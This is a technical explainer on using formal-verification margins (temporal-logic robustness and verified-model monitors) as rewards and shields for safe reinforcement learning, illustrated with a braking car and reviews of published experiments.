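# Safety margins from formal verification as a reward for reinforcement learning agents

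## Safety properties, verifiers and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to prefer actions that earn larger rewards. In formal verification, which comes from hardware and software engineering, an engineer specifies exactly what a system must never do, and a program tries to prove that the system never does it. Researchers have been combining the two for about a decade, chiefly because reinforcement learning alone does not guarantee safety. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to exploration, since an agent has to try actions to learn where they lead, and some lead to harm.

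For example, a car is travelling at v metres per second towards a stop line d metres away, which it must never cross. A learned controller sets the car's acceleration ten times a second. The brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s², so it needs at least v²/10 metres to stop. That is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s.

### What the agent learns from

The state is the description of the situation that the next moment depends on, here the pair (d, v). The action is the acceleration the controller picks. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities for several actions, to each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Researchers call this a Markov decision process if the probabilities of the next state depend only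 on the current state and action.

The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward twenty steps away counts for about 82% of its full value when γ = 0.99 and about 12% when γ = 0.9. Because outcomes are partly random, training aims to maximize the expected return, the average over all possible runs. This can conflict with safety, because the average can be excellent even if one run in a thousand ends past the line.

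If we teach the car about the line by subtracting from the reward when it crosses, the penalty comes well after the mistake that caused the crossing. Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s and is 40 metres away, so that full braking would just suffice. The agent coasts for half a second and is now 30 metres away, too close to stop before the line. It brakes as hard as it can and crosses two seconds later at 10 m/s. The mistake was coasting, but the penalty follows twenty correct decisions to brake. Learning algorithms can link the penalty to earlier states through repetition, so the agent has to cross the line again and again before it learns when to brake. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* with the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the car has to slow down long before anyone could detect a fall.

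Experiments partly support this. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 at the moment of failure. In one world, the agent could slip on tilted tiles into lava. With that reward alone, it reached a reasonable score but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the agent never learned to avoid it. The number of times it was caught rose steadily until training ended. These results are averages over five runs in toy environments. Because the size of the penalty was fixed, they cannot show how much of the problem came from the penalty being late and how much from it being small. On the slippery tiles, some risk of the −1 penalty may have been worth taking for a chance at the +1 reward.

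Raising the penalty can also hinder learning. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) observed in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* that low collision penalties can produce reckless movement, while high ones can discourage the agent from exploring at all. An experiment in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) used a penalty of −1000 in a simulated spaceship task, matched to the scale of the task's reward. The agent earned that reward only on reaching its target, and each boundary crossing sent it back to the start. Training often failed to converge because so many attempts ended before the agent had learned anything about the target.

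### Properties, proofs and counterexamples

A safety property is a precise statement that some bad condition never occurs. Any run of the system either satisfies it or violates it. Alshiekh and colleagues give a technical test, which is that if a run violates a safety property, some finite initial part of the run is enough to establish the violation, whatever happens afterwards. "The water in the tank never falls below one litre" passes this test, and so does "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Deadlines also pass, because a missed deadline can be established as soon as the time is up. "The car eventually reaches the line" fails, because a car that hasn't arrived yet might still arrive later. A parked car satisfies the stop-line property, so a designer needs another reward to make the car go anywhere.

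The specification is a formula meant to express the desired property. Authors commonly write it in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not". For the car, the specification is "always d ≥ 0". Even this formula is easy to get wrong. If d is the distance from a sensor on the rear axle, the formula can hold while the front half of the car is over the line. A proof shows only that the system satisfies the formula, so it would not reveal this mistake.

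A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a property holds in every case in a stated set or to find a counterexample, which is a particular state or run in which the property fails. For the car, a counterexample might be "d = 38, v = 20, and the controller coasts". Engineers can inspect a counterexample, replay it or train on it. Some tools only look for counterexamples, which is called falsification. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) stress in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that finding a counterexample disproves the property, but failing to find one does not prove it, because the search is not exhaustive.

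A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time and memory, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. A sound verifier may still answer "unknown" on hard cases, which takes some of the engineer's time but doesn't lead anyone to trust a false proof. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists Marabou and NeuralSAT as sound and complete tools for neural networks, and NNV 2.0 as sound only. Several others are complete only when paired with an exhaustive search or an additional solver.

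Every proof about a physical system also depends on a model of that system. The proof that the car can stop assumes that its brakes deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver 3 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s would then take about 67 metres instead of 40. To check that behaviour stays within the verified model, a computer evaluates a formula called a monitor on measured states while the system runs. A monitor can compare the car's actual loss of speed with the loss the model predicts. It can also check, before the car moves, whether the model permits the chosen acceleration. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch describes such monitors as a way of making a proof's assumptions explicit in the running system. They need only arithmetic on current measurements, because a theorem prover has done the computationally demanding reasoning in advance.

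### A run, a network, a closed loop

"We verified the controller" can mean several things, depending on what the engineer put under examination.

A single recorded run is the easiest thing to check. The car drives to the line, a computer logs d and v, and a program evaluates the formula on the log. This requires no model of the car, and Manganaris and colleagues point to efficient algorithms for it, some of which work while the run is still in progress. The result applies only to that run. Ten thousand logs without a violation are good evidence about the conditions under which somebody drove the car, but they don't establish what it does at a speed nobody tried.

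One can instead check the policy network alone over a region of inputs, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification. The engineer supplies a set of inputs and a set of unacceptable outputs, and the verifier determines whether any of those inputs leads to an unacceptable output. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and its policy must never select "forward" for any sensor reading within the expected noise. For the car, the verifier might check that the network commands full braking at every speed between 19 and 21 m/s and every distance between 30 and 45 metres. One proof covers all of the infinitely many states in that range. But the check doesn't model how the car moves, so someone still has to show that full braking keeps it behind the line.

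That last question concerns the closed loop of policy and environment, in which each action changes the state that the network sees next. Marzari and colleagues call its analysis multi-step verification, which checks whether any run from a given set of starting states can ever reach an unsafe one. This is usually what people mean when they ask if a controller is safe. A step-wise answer is no substitute, because a policy can respond sensibly to small disturbances at every step and still fail over a long horizon as small errors compound. Multi-step verification requires a model of the dynamics and much more computation. A common method starts with a set of states and calculates, step by step, a slightly enlarged set that is certain to contain every state the system could occupy next. These enlargements accumulate, and Mitsch notes that in practice they limit guarantees to a few seconds at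 most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

Even the step-wise problem is hard to solve exactly. Many policy networks consist of units that pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For a fixed pattern of "on" and "off" units, the network is a linear function, which a verifier can handle easily. But fifty units allow up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, more than a thousand trillion, and in the worst case an exact method may have to work through a large share of them. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of explosion in running time on every instance. Faster tools calculate outer limits on what the network can output. If those limits exclude every unacceptable output, the property is proved. Otherwise, the tool has to split the input region into smaller pieces and try again, or return "unknown".

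Mapping every state in which a policy fails is even harder. Marzari and colleagues class it as #P-hard, a label for problems of counting all solutions, whereas NP-hardness concerns finding one. In their survey's timings for VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region. A method using conservative approximations covered 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds, and one based on sampling covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. A training run may need thousands of these checks, so such differences largely determine which kinds of verification can be used in training.

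### Rewarding safety and enforcing it

The proposal under study is to train the agent on a number, called a margin, instead of the verdict "crossed" or "did not cross". The margin is positive when the property holds and negative when it fails, and its size measures how far the case lies from the boundary. Researchers have derived margins from formulas, from monitors, from calculations of what can still be avoided, and from verifiers run on the network. Mitsch gives the main reason for using a margin in a reward. If it accounts for where an action leads, it can warn the agent without the system having to run until it fails.

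This is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward to guide learning, and it leaves the agent free to take any action. A shield, by contrast, is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the system carries them out. Pranger and Könighofer compute a shield by assigning a risk to each action in each state. The risk is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose and overrides unsafe choices. At 20 m/s, the stop-line shield would have to forbid coasting at less than 42 metres from the line, because coasting for another tenth of a second uses up 2 metres and braking takes 40.

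In the grid worlds described above, shielded agents learned the task quickly, fell into the lava only a few times on the slippery tiles, and consistently avoided the adversary. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield's guarantee holds relative to its model of the world, so if the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it. Pranger and Könighofer's tool is also limited to small state spaces because it has to list the model's states one by one.

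Könighofer and colleagues add that penalising unsafe actions during training gives no such guarantee, even when the model is right, because the finished policy can still choose one. But a controller that brakes in time by itself is much better than one that a shield constantly overrides. For this reason, Qian and Mitsch, who turned a monitor's formula into a reward in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, present shielding and reward shaping as complementary. They also warn that using a shield in training can make the agent less safe in operation, unless the agent has specifically learned how to get back to a safe state.

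## Turning a yes-or-no property into a margin

A program that returns only "true" or "false" cannot distinguish a car that stops ten metres before the line from one that stops ten centimetres before it. Both satisfy "always d ≥ 0", where d is the distance to the line, but the second car would have crossed on a slightly wetter road. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) illustrates the problem with a signal that must rise above 10 within two time units whenever it drops below −10. The paper plots two signals that satisfy this requirement, one of them only barely, and shows that a little noise makes that one fail.

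A quantitative semantics is a set of rules that turns a formula and a recorded run into one number, the run's trajectory margin, which many papers call its robustness. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler give the rules in a form that needs only arithmetic on logged values. They write their formulas in signal temporal logic, whose basic statements are inequalities between measured quantities.

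### The rules

Suppose the car starts 27 metres from the line at 14 m/s and brakes steadily at 4 m/s². It stops after 3.5 seconds, having travelled 14²/8 = 24.5 metres, which leaves it 2.5 metres short of the line. The speed limit is 15 m/s. Before applying the rules, the engineer writes every comparison in the form f ≥ 0, so "v ≤ 15" becomes "15 − v ≥ 0".

| Part of the formula | Its value | In the braking run |
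|---|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | f | "v ≤ 15" at the start: 15 − 14 = 1 |
| not A | the value of A with its sign changed | "not (v ≤ 15)" at the start: −1 |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values | "d ≥ 0 and v ≤ 15" at the start: min(27, 1) = 1 |
| A or B | the larger of the two values | "d ≥ 0 or v ≤ 15" at the start: max(27, 1) = 27 |
| always A | the smallest value of A over time | "always d ≥ 0": 2.5, when the car has stopped |
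| eventually A | the largest value of A over time | "eventually d ≤ 3": 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 |

For the full requirement, "always (d ≥ 0 and v ≤ 15)", the smallest distance is 2.5, at the end of the run, and the smallest speed margin is 1, at the beginning. The trajectory margin is min(2.5, 1) = 1.

The rules work from the inside of a formula outwards, so they also cover nested formulas. A deadline such as "within four seconds" limits the period over which the computer takes the minimum or maximum. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of B's value and the negative of A's value. For example, a signal that rests at 0 scores 10 on Fainekos and Pappas's requirement because it stays 10 units away from the value that would require it to rise.

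The margin is quick to compute. Donzé and Maler's algorithm evaluates the comparisons first and then works up through the formula, in time proportional to the formula's length. But if the formula concerns the whole run, the margin can't be computed until the run ends. In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, for example, Curry and Speranzon (2026) trained an agent on games of about 195 time steps and gave it the margin as a reward only at the end of each game.

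### What the sign proves

Fainekos and Pappas proved that a run with a positive margin satisfies the formula and a run with a negative margin violates it. This follows from checking each rule in turn. An "and" takes the minimum of its parts' margins, which is positive exactly when all of them are positive. An "or" takes the maximum, which is positive exactly when at least one of them is. A "not" flips the sign. Over a finite log, "always" is a long "and" and "eventually" is a long "or", with one part for each moment.

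A property can be either true or false when its margin is exactly zero. If the car stops on the line, then d = 0, so "d ≥ 0" is true and "d > 0" is false. Both have the value 0 because the first rule uses only f and ignores whether the inequality is strict. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied, which is correct for "d ≥ 0" but wrong for its negation, which is false on the line but also has the value 0. It is safer to treat zero as undecided.

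### When the size is a distance

Fainekos and Pappas worked out when a margin of 1 means that a run is one unit away from failure. They define the distance between two runs as the largest gap between them at any one moment. The true distance to violation is then the distance from the recorded run to the nearest run that breaks the formula. Every other run inside a tube of that radius around the recorded run gets the same verdict.

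Finding the widest such tube would require a description of all the runs that satisfy the formula, which is rarely available. The rules give a conservative estimate instead. Fainekos and Pappas proved that the size of the margin never exceeds the true distance, so a tube of that radius is always valid. For the braking car, any run that stays less than 1 metre and 1 m/s from the recorded distance and speed also satisfies the requirement. If an engineer can show that sensor noise and gusts of wind cause smaller deviations than this, the recorded run is enough to show that all its disturbed versions satisfy the requirement too.

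The same reasoning helps with gaps between measurements. A log with ten readings a second can miss a brief breach of the speed limit between two of them. But if neither the engine nor the brakes can change the speed by more than 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second, a margin of 1 m/s at every reading rules out such a breach.

For a satisfied formula built only from "and" and "always", the margin equals the true distance. Many safety properties have this form, including the car's. If a formula contains "or", the margin can be too small. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The rules measure each range separately, and the signal is 1 unit from the nearest edge of each, so they return 1. But the two ranges together cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move almost 2 units without a violation. In an extreme case,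 the signal must always be at least 0 or at most 0. Every signal satisfies this, but the rules still return 0 for a signal that stays at 0.

These results also assume that each comparison measures a distance. Fainekos and Pappas ensure this by using the distance from the current state to the boundary of the permitted set as the comparison's value. Donzé and Maler use whatever f the engineer has written. "d ≥ 0", "100d ≥ 0" and "d³ ≥ 0" are the same property, but their margins for the braking run are 2.5, 250 and about 15.6. Donzé and Maler therefore guarantee only that the verdict cannot change as long as the value of every f changes by less than the margin.

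This distinction matters for a quantity such as d − v²/10, the room left after the car's minimum braking distance. At 20 m/s, a value of 2 means the car has two metres to spare, but driving just 1 m/s faster adds about 4 metres to the braking distance and makes the value negative. The value has the right sign, but it doesn't measure how large an error in speed the car can tolerate.

The margin also doesn't measure timing. Suppose the car must slow to below 0.1 m/s at some moment in the first four seconds. It earns a margin of 0.1 whether it stops after 3.5 seconds or after 3.99. Donzé and Maler define a separate time margin, which measures how far events could shift before the verdict changes. For the stop at 3.5 seconds, the time margin is about half a second.

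### The choice of units

The car's trajectory margin of 1 comes from its speed. If the engineer logs speed in km/h, the limit becomes 54, the car starts at 50.4, and the margin becomes min(2.5, 3.6) = 2.5, which comes from its distance. The driving and the property are the same, but an agent rewarded with this margin now learns something different.

With speed in m/s, the smallest speed margin occurs at the first instant, before the agent has done anything. As long as the car stops at least a metre short, changing how it brakes can't raise the score above 1. Every steady braking rate from about 3.8 to 5 m/s² earns exactly 1, although the car stops 1.2 metres short at the lowest rate and 7.4 metres short at the highest. With speed in km/h, harder braking raises the score until the car stops 3.6 metres short. Measuring true distances doesn't remove the problem, since somebody still has to decide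 how many metres count as much as 1 m/s.

Qian and Mitsch had this problem with a vehicle monitor that compares positions, speeds and accelerations and combines them into one number. They point out that a formal model doesn't include the relative importance of its requirements. For example, their model assumes a maximum braking force. A car with better brakes violates that assumption harmlessly, whereas exceeding a speed limit is a real violation.

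An engineer can rescale the values with a function that maps zero to zero and preserves the sign of every other number. The function can apply to the whole margin or only to the terms that contain certain variables. Converting speeds from m/s to km/h is one such rescaling. It can change how much the speed terms influence the margin, but it doesn't change whether the property holds, because that depends only on the margin's sign.

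Rescaling margins to strengthen large penalties can weaken small ones. One of Qian and Mitsch's examples cubes negative margins to punish violations more severely, which turns −2 into −8 but −0.5 into −0.125. For the speed limit, they take the cube root of violations smaller than one unit, so −0.5 becomes about −0.79. An engineer has to choose the rescaling by hand because it doesn't follow from the proof behind the monitor, and this choice determines much of what the agent learns.

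### Requirements behind the worst one

Even with sensible units, the minimum depends on one requirement at one moment. *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) compares two robots that must stay more than 1 metre from an obstacle. One travels 1.01 metres from it the whole time, and the other stays 5 metres away except for an instant at 1.01 metres. Both have a margin of 0.01 metres, although the first robot is in danger throughout and the second only for that instant.

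A learning agent therefore gets no reward for most improvements. A 20-second drive logged ten times a second yields about 400 values for the car's two requirements. Unless several values tie for the minimum, the margin changes only with the smallest, and its gradient with respect to the others is zero. This also affects algorithms that never differentiate the reward, because two runs that differ only in those other values earn the same reward. In *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, Singh and Saha (2022) call this the shadowing problem. Donzé and Maler note that at a tie the minimum has no single derivative, only one from the left and another from the right.

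Researchers have proposed replacing the minimum with some kind of average. Mehdipour and colleagues introduced a version in 2019 that combines arithmetic and geometric means. As Ahmad presents it, the engineer first scales all values r₁, …, r_N to lie between −1 and 1. If all of them are positive, the value of "and" is

((1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) ⋯ (1 + r_N))^(1/N) − 1.

Otherwise, it is the ordinary average of the values, with each positive value counted as 0. "Always" works the same way over time. A single violation therefore makes the result negative, however good the other values are, and the sign theorem still holds.

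Suppose each of Ahmad's robots produces four readings, and the engineer divides the margins by 10 to bring them into range. The first robot's readings are all 0.001, so its average is 0.001. The second robot has three readings of 0.4 and one of 0.001, which gives an average of about 0.287. The average distinguishes the robots as intended, but it no longer guarantees that a robot can withstand a disturbance of that size. On the original scale, 0.287 corresponds to almost 3 metres, while a shift of 1 centimetre towards the obstacle would break the requirement. The average is also discontinuous, because it stays near 0.287 as the second robot's smallest reading shrinks towards zero, then drops to 0 when that reading reaches zero.

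Smoothed semantics avoid such jumps. The most common one replaces the minimum with

−(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·r₁) + e^(−k·r₂) + … + e^(−k·r_n)),

where k is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The smallest r produces the largest exponential and so dominates the sum. As k grows, the result approaches the true minimum. The formula is smooth everywhere, but its result is always somewhat below the minimum, by as much as ln(n)/k when all n values are equal. With 400 values and k = 10, the shortfall can reach 0.6, so a run in which every value is 0.5 scores about −0.1 although it violates nothing.

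Half of the sign theorem therefore no longer holds for this version. For a formula that uses only "and" and "always", a positive score still proves that the run is safe, but a negative score no longer proves a violation. For "or" and "eventually", the corresponding smooth maximum overestimates the true maximum, so a run that fails can still get a positive score.

Singh and Saha classify this formula as smooth but say it does not solve shadowing. How much shadowing remains depends on k. For the braking car's two margins, 2.5 and 1, a small improvement in the larger one raises the combined margin by 18% of that improvement when k = 1, and by less than a millionth of it when k = 10. Setting k = 1 therefore rewards progress on both requirements, but it makes the shortfall ten times as large as with k = 10.

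No choice of formula removes all these defects at once. Singh and Saha cite a proof by Várnai and Dimarogonas that no version of "and" can keep the sign theorem, be smooth, and return r when all its inputs equal r. Suppose two requirements have margins x and y. If x is positive and y = 0, the combined value must be 0, because the slightest increase in y must make it positive and the slightest decrease must make it negative. So, starting from x = y = 0, raising x alone changes nothing, and neither does raising y alone. For a smooth function, the initial rate of change when both rise together is the sum of those two separate rates, which is zero. This contradicts the third property, which requires the combined value to rise exactly as fast as x and y when they are equal.

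Singh and Saha chose to give up the sign theorem. Their semantics adds the margins, subtracts a smoothed version of the gap between the largest and the smallest, and divides by the number of margins. With their settings, a car that is 0.2 metres past the line and 1 m/s below the speed limit scores about +0.17. They argue that this is acceptable in a reward because an agent can learn the desired behaviour from a specification too strict to satisfy, even if its scores stay negative throughout training.

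That argument holds when a stricter threshold lowers every run's score by the same amount, which keeps the runs in the same order. An average can change the order, because a better speed margin can make up for crossing the line. Singh and Saha's controllers did well in their comparison of semantics, so the compromise can be useful for training. But a positive score under their semantics doesn't mean a run was safe, so someone still has to check the run with the ordinary rules, as Singh and Saha did in their evaluation.

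### Equalities in monitor formulas

Qian and Mitsch apply similar rules to the monitor of a verified model. The monitor is a set of comparisons, joined by "and", "or" and "not", between the state before the agent chooses an action and the state just after. It contains no "always" or "eventually" because the theorem prover has already accounted for what could happen later in the arithmetic of those comparisons.

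A simplified version of their monitor for the stop-line car, with a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², is

(d > S and −5 ≤ a ≤ 3) or (d ≤ S and a = −5).

Here a is the chosen acceleration, and S is the braking distance plus an allowance for another 0.1 seconds at full acceleration. At 20 m/s, S is about 43.2 metres. Beyond that distance, the car can use any acceleration within its limits. At shorter distances, it must brake as hard as it can.

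The equality a = −5 is a problem under the ordinary rules because its value can never be positive. It means "a + 5 ≥ 0 and −(a + 5) ≥ 0", so its value is −|a + 5|. Suppose the car is 41 metres from the line at 20 m/s and brakes fully, as it should. The first bracket has the value −2.2, because d is 2.2 metres less than S. In the second bracket, "d ≤ S" has the value 2.2 and the equality has the value 0, so the minimum is 0. The correct action therefore scores 0, which doesn't show whether the property holds. Changes in the other requirements don't affect this score as long as those requirements hold.

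Qian and Mitsch therefore treat an "and" that contains an equality as a special case. If the equality holds, they leave it out and use the value of the remaining parts. If it fails, the value is minus the size of the error, regardless of the other parts' values. Full braking at 41 metres now scores 2.2, and braking at only 4 m/s² scores −1.

They prove that the sign still agrees with the monitor's verdict. A positive value means the monitor accepts the action, a negative value means it rejects the action, and zero is inconclusive in general. If the formula joins its comparisons only with "and" and "or", zero counts as accepted when all the comparisons are ≥, ≤ or =, and as rejected when all of them are strict (>, < or ≠). The stop-line monitor mixes both kinds, so zero remains undecided there.

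The lemma concerns only the sign of the repaired number, and its size can still jump. At 41 metres, the score rises from −0.01 to 2.2 when braking increases from 4.99 to 5 m/s². A policy that outputs real numbers will seldom produce an acceleration of exactly −5 m/s² unless the software clips its output there, so the agent may rarely receive the higher score.

The 2.2 measures how far the car has entered the zone where full braking is compulsory, not how safe the car is. This score grows as the car gets closer to the line. At 35 metres and 20 m/s, full braking scores 8.2, although the car needs 40 metres to stop and will cross the line. The monitor correctly accepts the action, since the model permits full braking there. But the proof that the car stays behind the line applies only if the car started from a state in which it could still stop.

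## Rewards from the monitor of a verified model

A monitor's proof applies only as long as the real system behaves like the verified model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) presents a learning method that blocks unproved actions while the model fits, as a shield does. When the model stops fitting, a variant of the method turns the monitor's yes-or-no check into a number and uses it as the agent's reward. Qian and Mitsch later dropped the blocking and used a monitor's margin as part of the reward throughout training.

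### Blocking actions while the model fits

Fulton and Platzer use two monitors. The controller monitor checks proposed actions against the verified model, and the model monitor checks whether the last step matched the model's predictions. Suppose the stop-line car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes fully. The model predicts a speed of 19.5 m/s a tenth of a second later. If the road is wet and the car's speed is still 19.7 m/s, the model monitor returns "false".

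Each step of training then runs as follows:

1. The computer evaluates the model monitor on the step that has just ended.
2. If the result is "true", the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If the result is "false", the agent may choose any action.
4. The environment moves to its next state, and the learning algorithm updates the policy.

Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model describes the environment accurately, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even while it is still learning. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every permitted step and implies safety. For the stop-line car, the invariant is d ≥ v²/10, meaning the car can still stop in time. Full braking preserves it because the stopping distance and the distance to the line shrink at the same rate. The controller monitor permits other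 actions only if they leave enough room to stop, so the invariant holds after every step, whichever learning algorithm is used. The guarantee extends to the finished policy if the engineer also supplies a fallback policy known to be safe.

The model monitor checks each step after it has happened, so it can't prevent the first departure from the model. After that departure, the proof no longer gives any reason to prefer the permitted actions, so the method lets the agent try others. In the variant with a numerical reward, the agent then receives a reward for reducing the distance between the current state and the behaviour the model describes. On the wet road, that distance could be the 0.2 m/s by which the measured speed exceeds the prediction.

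This number measures agreement with the model, which can differ from safety. If the wet road affects only braking, a coasting car moves exactly as the model predicts, so coasting towards the line earns the best score. Because the car's motion then matches the model again, the controller monitor requires full braking at the next step, and that braking produces another mismatch. The car could end up braking only half the time.

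### Crash counts in a cruise-control simulation

Fulton and Platzer tested their method on a simulated car that must follow another without hitting it. The state consists of the gap and the relative speed, and the car can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. The agent learned by Q-learning, using a table to store the estimated return for every pair of state and action. Fulton and Platzer then ran the trained policy from 12,848 starting states, excluding those from which even full braking would end in a crash. In each run, the car crashed, lost the leader by falling behind, or followed steadily.

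With an accurate model and 100,000 training steps, the restricted agent never crashed. But it fell behind from 12,375 starting states (96%) and followed steadily from only 473. Falling behind is safe in this model, so the proof doesn't rule it out. Ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492 states, only slightly fewer than the 10,644 it crashed from after 1,000 steps. It had learned very little, so it is a weak baseline.

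The next experiment broke the model's assumptions. With 5% probability, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together, which the model doesn't allow for. The restricted agent crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,500 each time. The restriction therefore remained useful when the model was slightly wrong. A final comparison added the numerical reward:

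| Disturbance rate | Crashing states without the numerical reward | Crashing states with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

There were fewer crashes with the numerical reward at every rate, but the differences are too small to show that it helped. At 5%, the difference is one crash, while the basic method's count varied by four with the length of training. At 50%, the difference is seven crashes. If crashes from different starting states were independent, the difference between two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of about nine, so chance could easily produce a difference of seven.

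The crashes are not fully independent either, because all the runs in a count use the same learned policy, and one bad entry in its table can cause several crashes. Fulton and Platzer, who describe their experiments as preliminary, report no repeated training runs, so we cannot tell how much the counts would change with different random numbers. Some of the crashes were unavoidable whatever the reward, because a single disturbance closes any gap of less than two units.

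### Charging for violations at every step

Qian and Mitsch trained a car to drive along a road with changing speed limits and blocked none of its actions. They used the simulator from *LongiControl* by Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues (2021). Its standard reward subtracts four penalties at every step: one for deviating from the speed limit, one for using energy, one for jerky driving and one for speeding. The first penalty is the same for driving 5 km/h too fast as for driving 5 km/h too slowly. Dohmen and colleagues found that an agent trained on this penalty alone broke the speed limits. When they added the speeding penalty, a fixed 1 for every step above the limit, the agent complied.

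Qian and Mitsch replaced that fixed penalty with the margin of a monitor they derived from a verified model of a train protection system. The penalty then grows with the violation and comes earlier. Suppose the stop-line car is 41 metres from the line at 20 m/s and coasts. A tenth of a second later, it is 39 metres away and needs 40 metres to stop. The simplified monitor from the previous section immediately gives the decision to coast a margin of −2.2, more than three seconds before the car crosses the line.

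The stop-line monitor can give a safe action a negative margin. Mitsch's interpretation, that an action with a negative margin will inevitably lead to a violation unless a safe fallback replaces it, is therefore too strong for this monitor. For example, coasting at 42.5 metres from the line scores −0.7, although it leaves the car 40.5 metres away, which is enough to stop. The score is negative because the monitor allows for full acceleration even if the car doesn't accelerate. Such false alarms make the agent a little more cautious than it needs to be.

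Rewarding the agent for positive margins makes it much more cautious. Far from the line, the stop-line monitor's margin for an acceleration a is the smallest of d − S, a + 5 and 3 − a, where S is the distance at which full braking becomes compulsory. Full acceleration is safe there but scores 0. The highest score is 4, at a = −1, halfway between the car's limits. Used as a reward, this margin encourages the agent to brake gently on an empty road.

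Once the car has stopped, the agent can collect a reward of 4 at every step by keeping the brake lightly applied, for a discounted total of 400 when γ = 0.99. If the car instead drives up and stops within 3 metres of the line, the margin stays below 3, so the total counted from arrival is less than 300. A one-off reward of 50 for arriving would not make up for this loss of more than 100.

Qian and Mitsch avoid this by capping the safety reward at zero. The agent receives only the task reward when the monitor accepts an action, and the task reward plus the negative margin when the monitor rejects it. A parked car and a moving one now both receive a safety reward of zero, so the reward of 50 determines which scores higher. However, the reward no longer distinguishes a narrow positive margin from a wide one. An engineer who wants a buffer can put it in the specification instead, for example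 by moving the stop line two metres closer.

Qian and Mitsch also describe rewards that favour a particular distance from the boundary. One gives a reward of 1/margin when the margin is positive, to encourage driving close to a limit without exceeding it. This is risky because a margin of 0.01 gives a reward of 100, while a margin of −0.01 gives a penalty of only 0.01. A policy that alternates between the two averages about 50 per step while violating the property half the time.

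With capping alone, a small violation brings only a small penalty. If driving slightly too fast adds 0.3 in task reward and subtracts 0.1 through the margin, the agent will speed. Qian and Mitsch therefore subtract a further fixed amount, 1 in their experiment, to outweigh the task reward. This works only if it applies to violations alone, as in their general definition. Their formula for the experiment, min(0, margin) − 1, would on its own also subtract 1 from every safe step. In runs of equal length, subtracting 1 from every step lowers all policies' scores equally, so it does not discourage violations.

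### What the agents learned

The agents trained with two settings of the monitor. The first required the car to slow down to a new speed limit by the point where that limit began, and the second gave it until the end of the zone. Qian and Mitsch chose the second setting to test whether the monitor could produce unusual driving. This setting lets a car enter a 40 km/h zone at 80 km/h, provided the car doesn't accelerate there and still has room to slow down before the zone ends. An agent that satisfies the monitor may therefore be breaking the posted limits.

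| Reward | Deadline for meeting a limit | Epochs until convergence | Did trained agents break the monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | none | 3,000 | not reported |
| Charge on violation | start of the zone | 1,250 | some did, when the next limit was lower |
| Charge on violation | end of the zone | 1,750 | no |
| Rescaled margin | end of the zone | 3,000 | yes, on entering the 40 km/h zone |
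| Potential-based shaping | end of the zone | 2,250 | no |

In the first setting, the agents that failed did so when they had to slow down for a lower speed limit, which is where a predictive monitor ought to help most. Qian and Mitsch suggest penalising violations more heavily or adding a shield.

The rescaled reward gave more weight to the terms that compare the car's speed with the limit. The agent trained with it favoured reaching 80 km/h by the end of the 80 km/h zone, and then violated the monitor's conditions on entering the next zone. The rescaling changed how much the agent gained or lost by each action without changing which actions the monitor accepts, and the agent learned to take one that the monitor rejects.

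The faster convergence is hard to interpret because the agents also differed in learning rate. Qian and Mitsch trained the baseline with a rate of 0.0001 and the others with 0.00001. A lower rate makes each update to the network's parameters smaller, which would normally slow training, so the monitor-based rewards may have sped up convergence by more than the measured difference. But the best rate can also depend on the reward, and the baseline might have converged sooner with a different rate.

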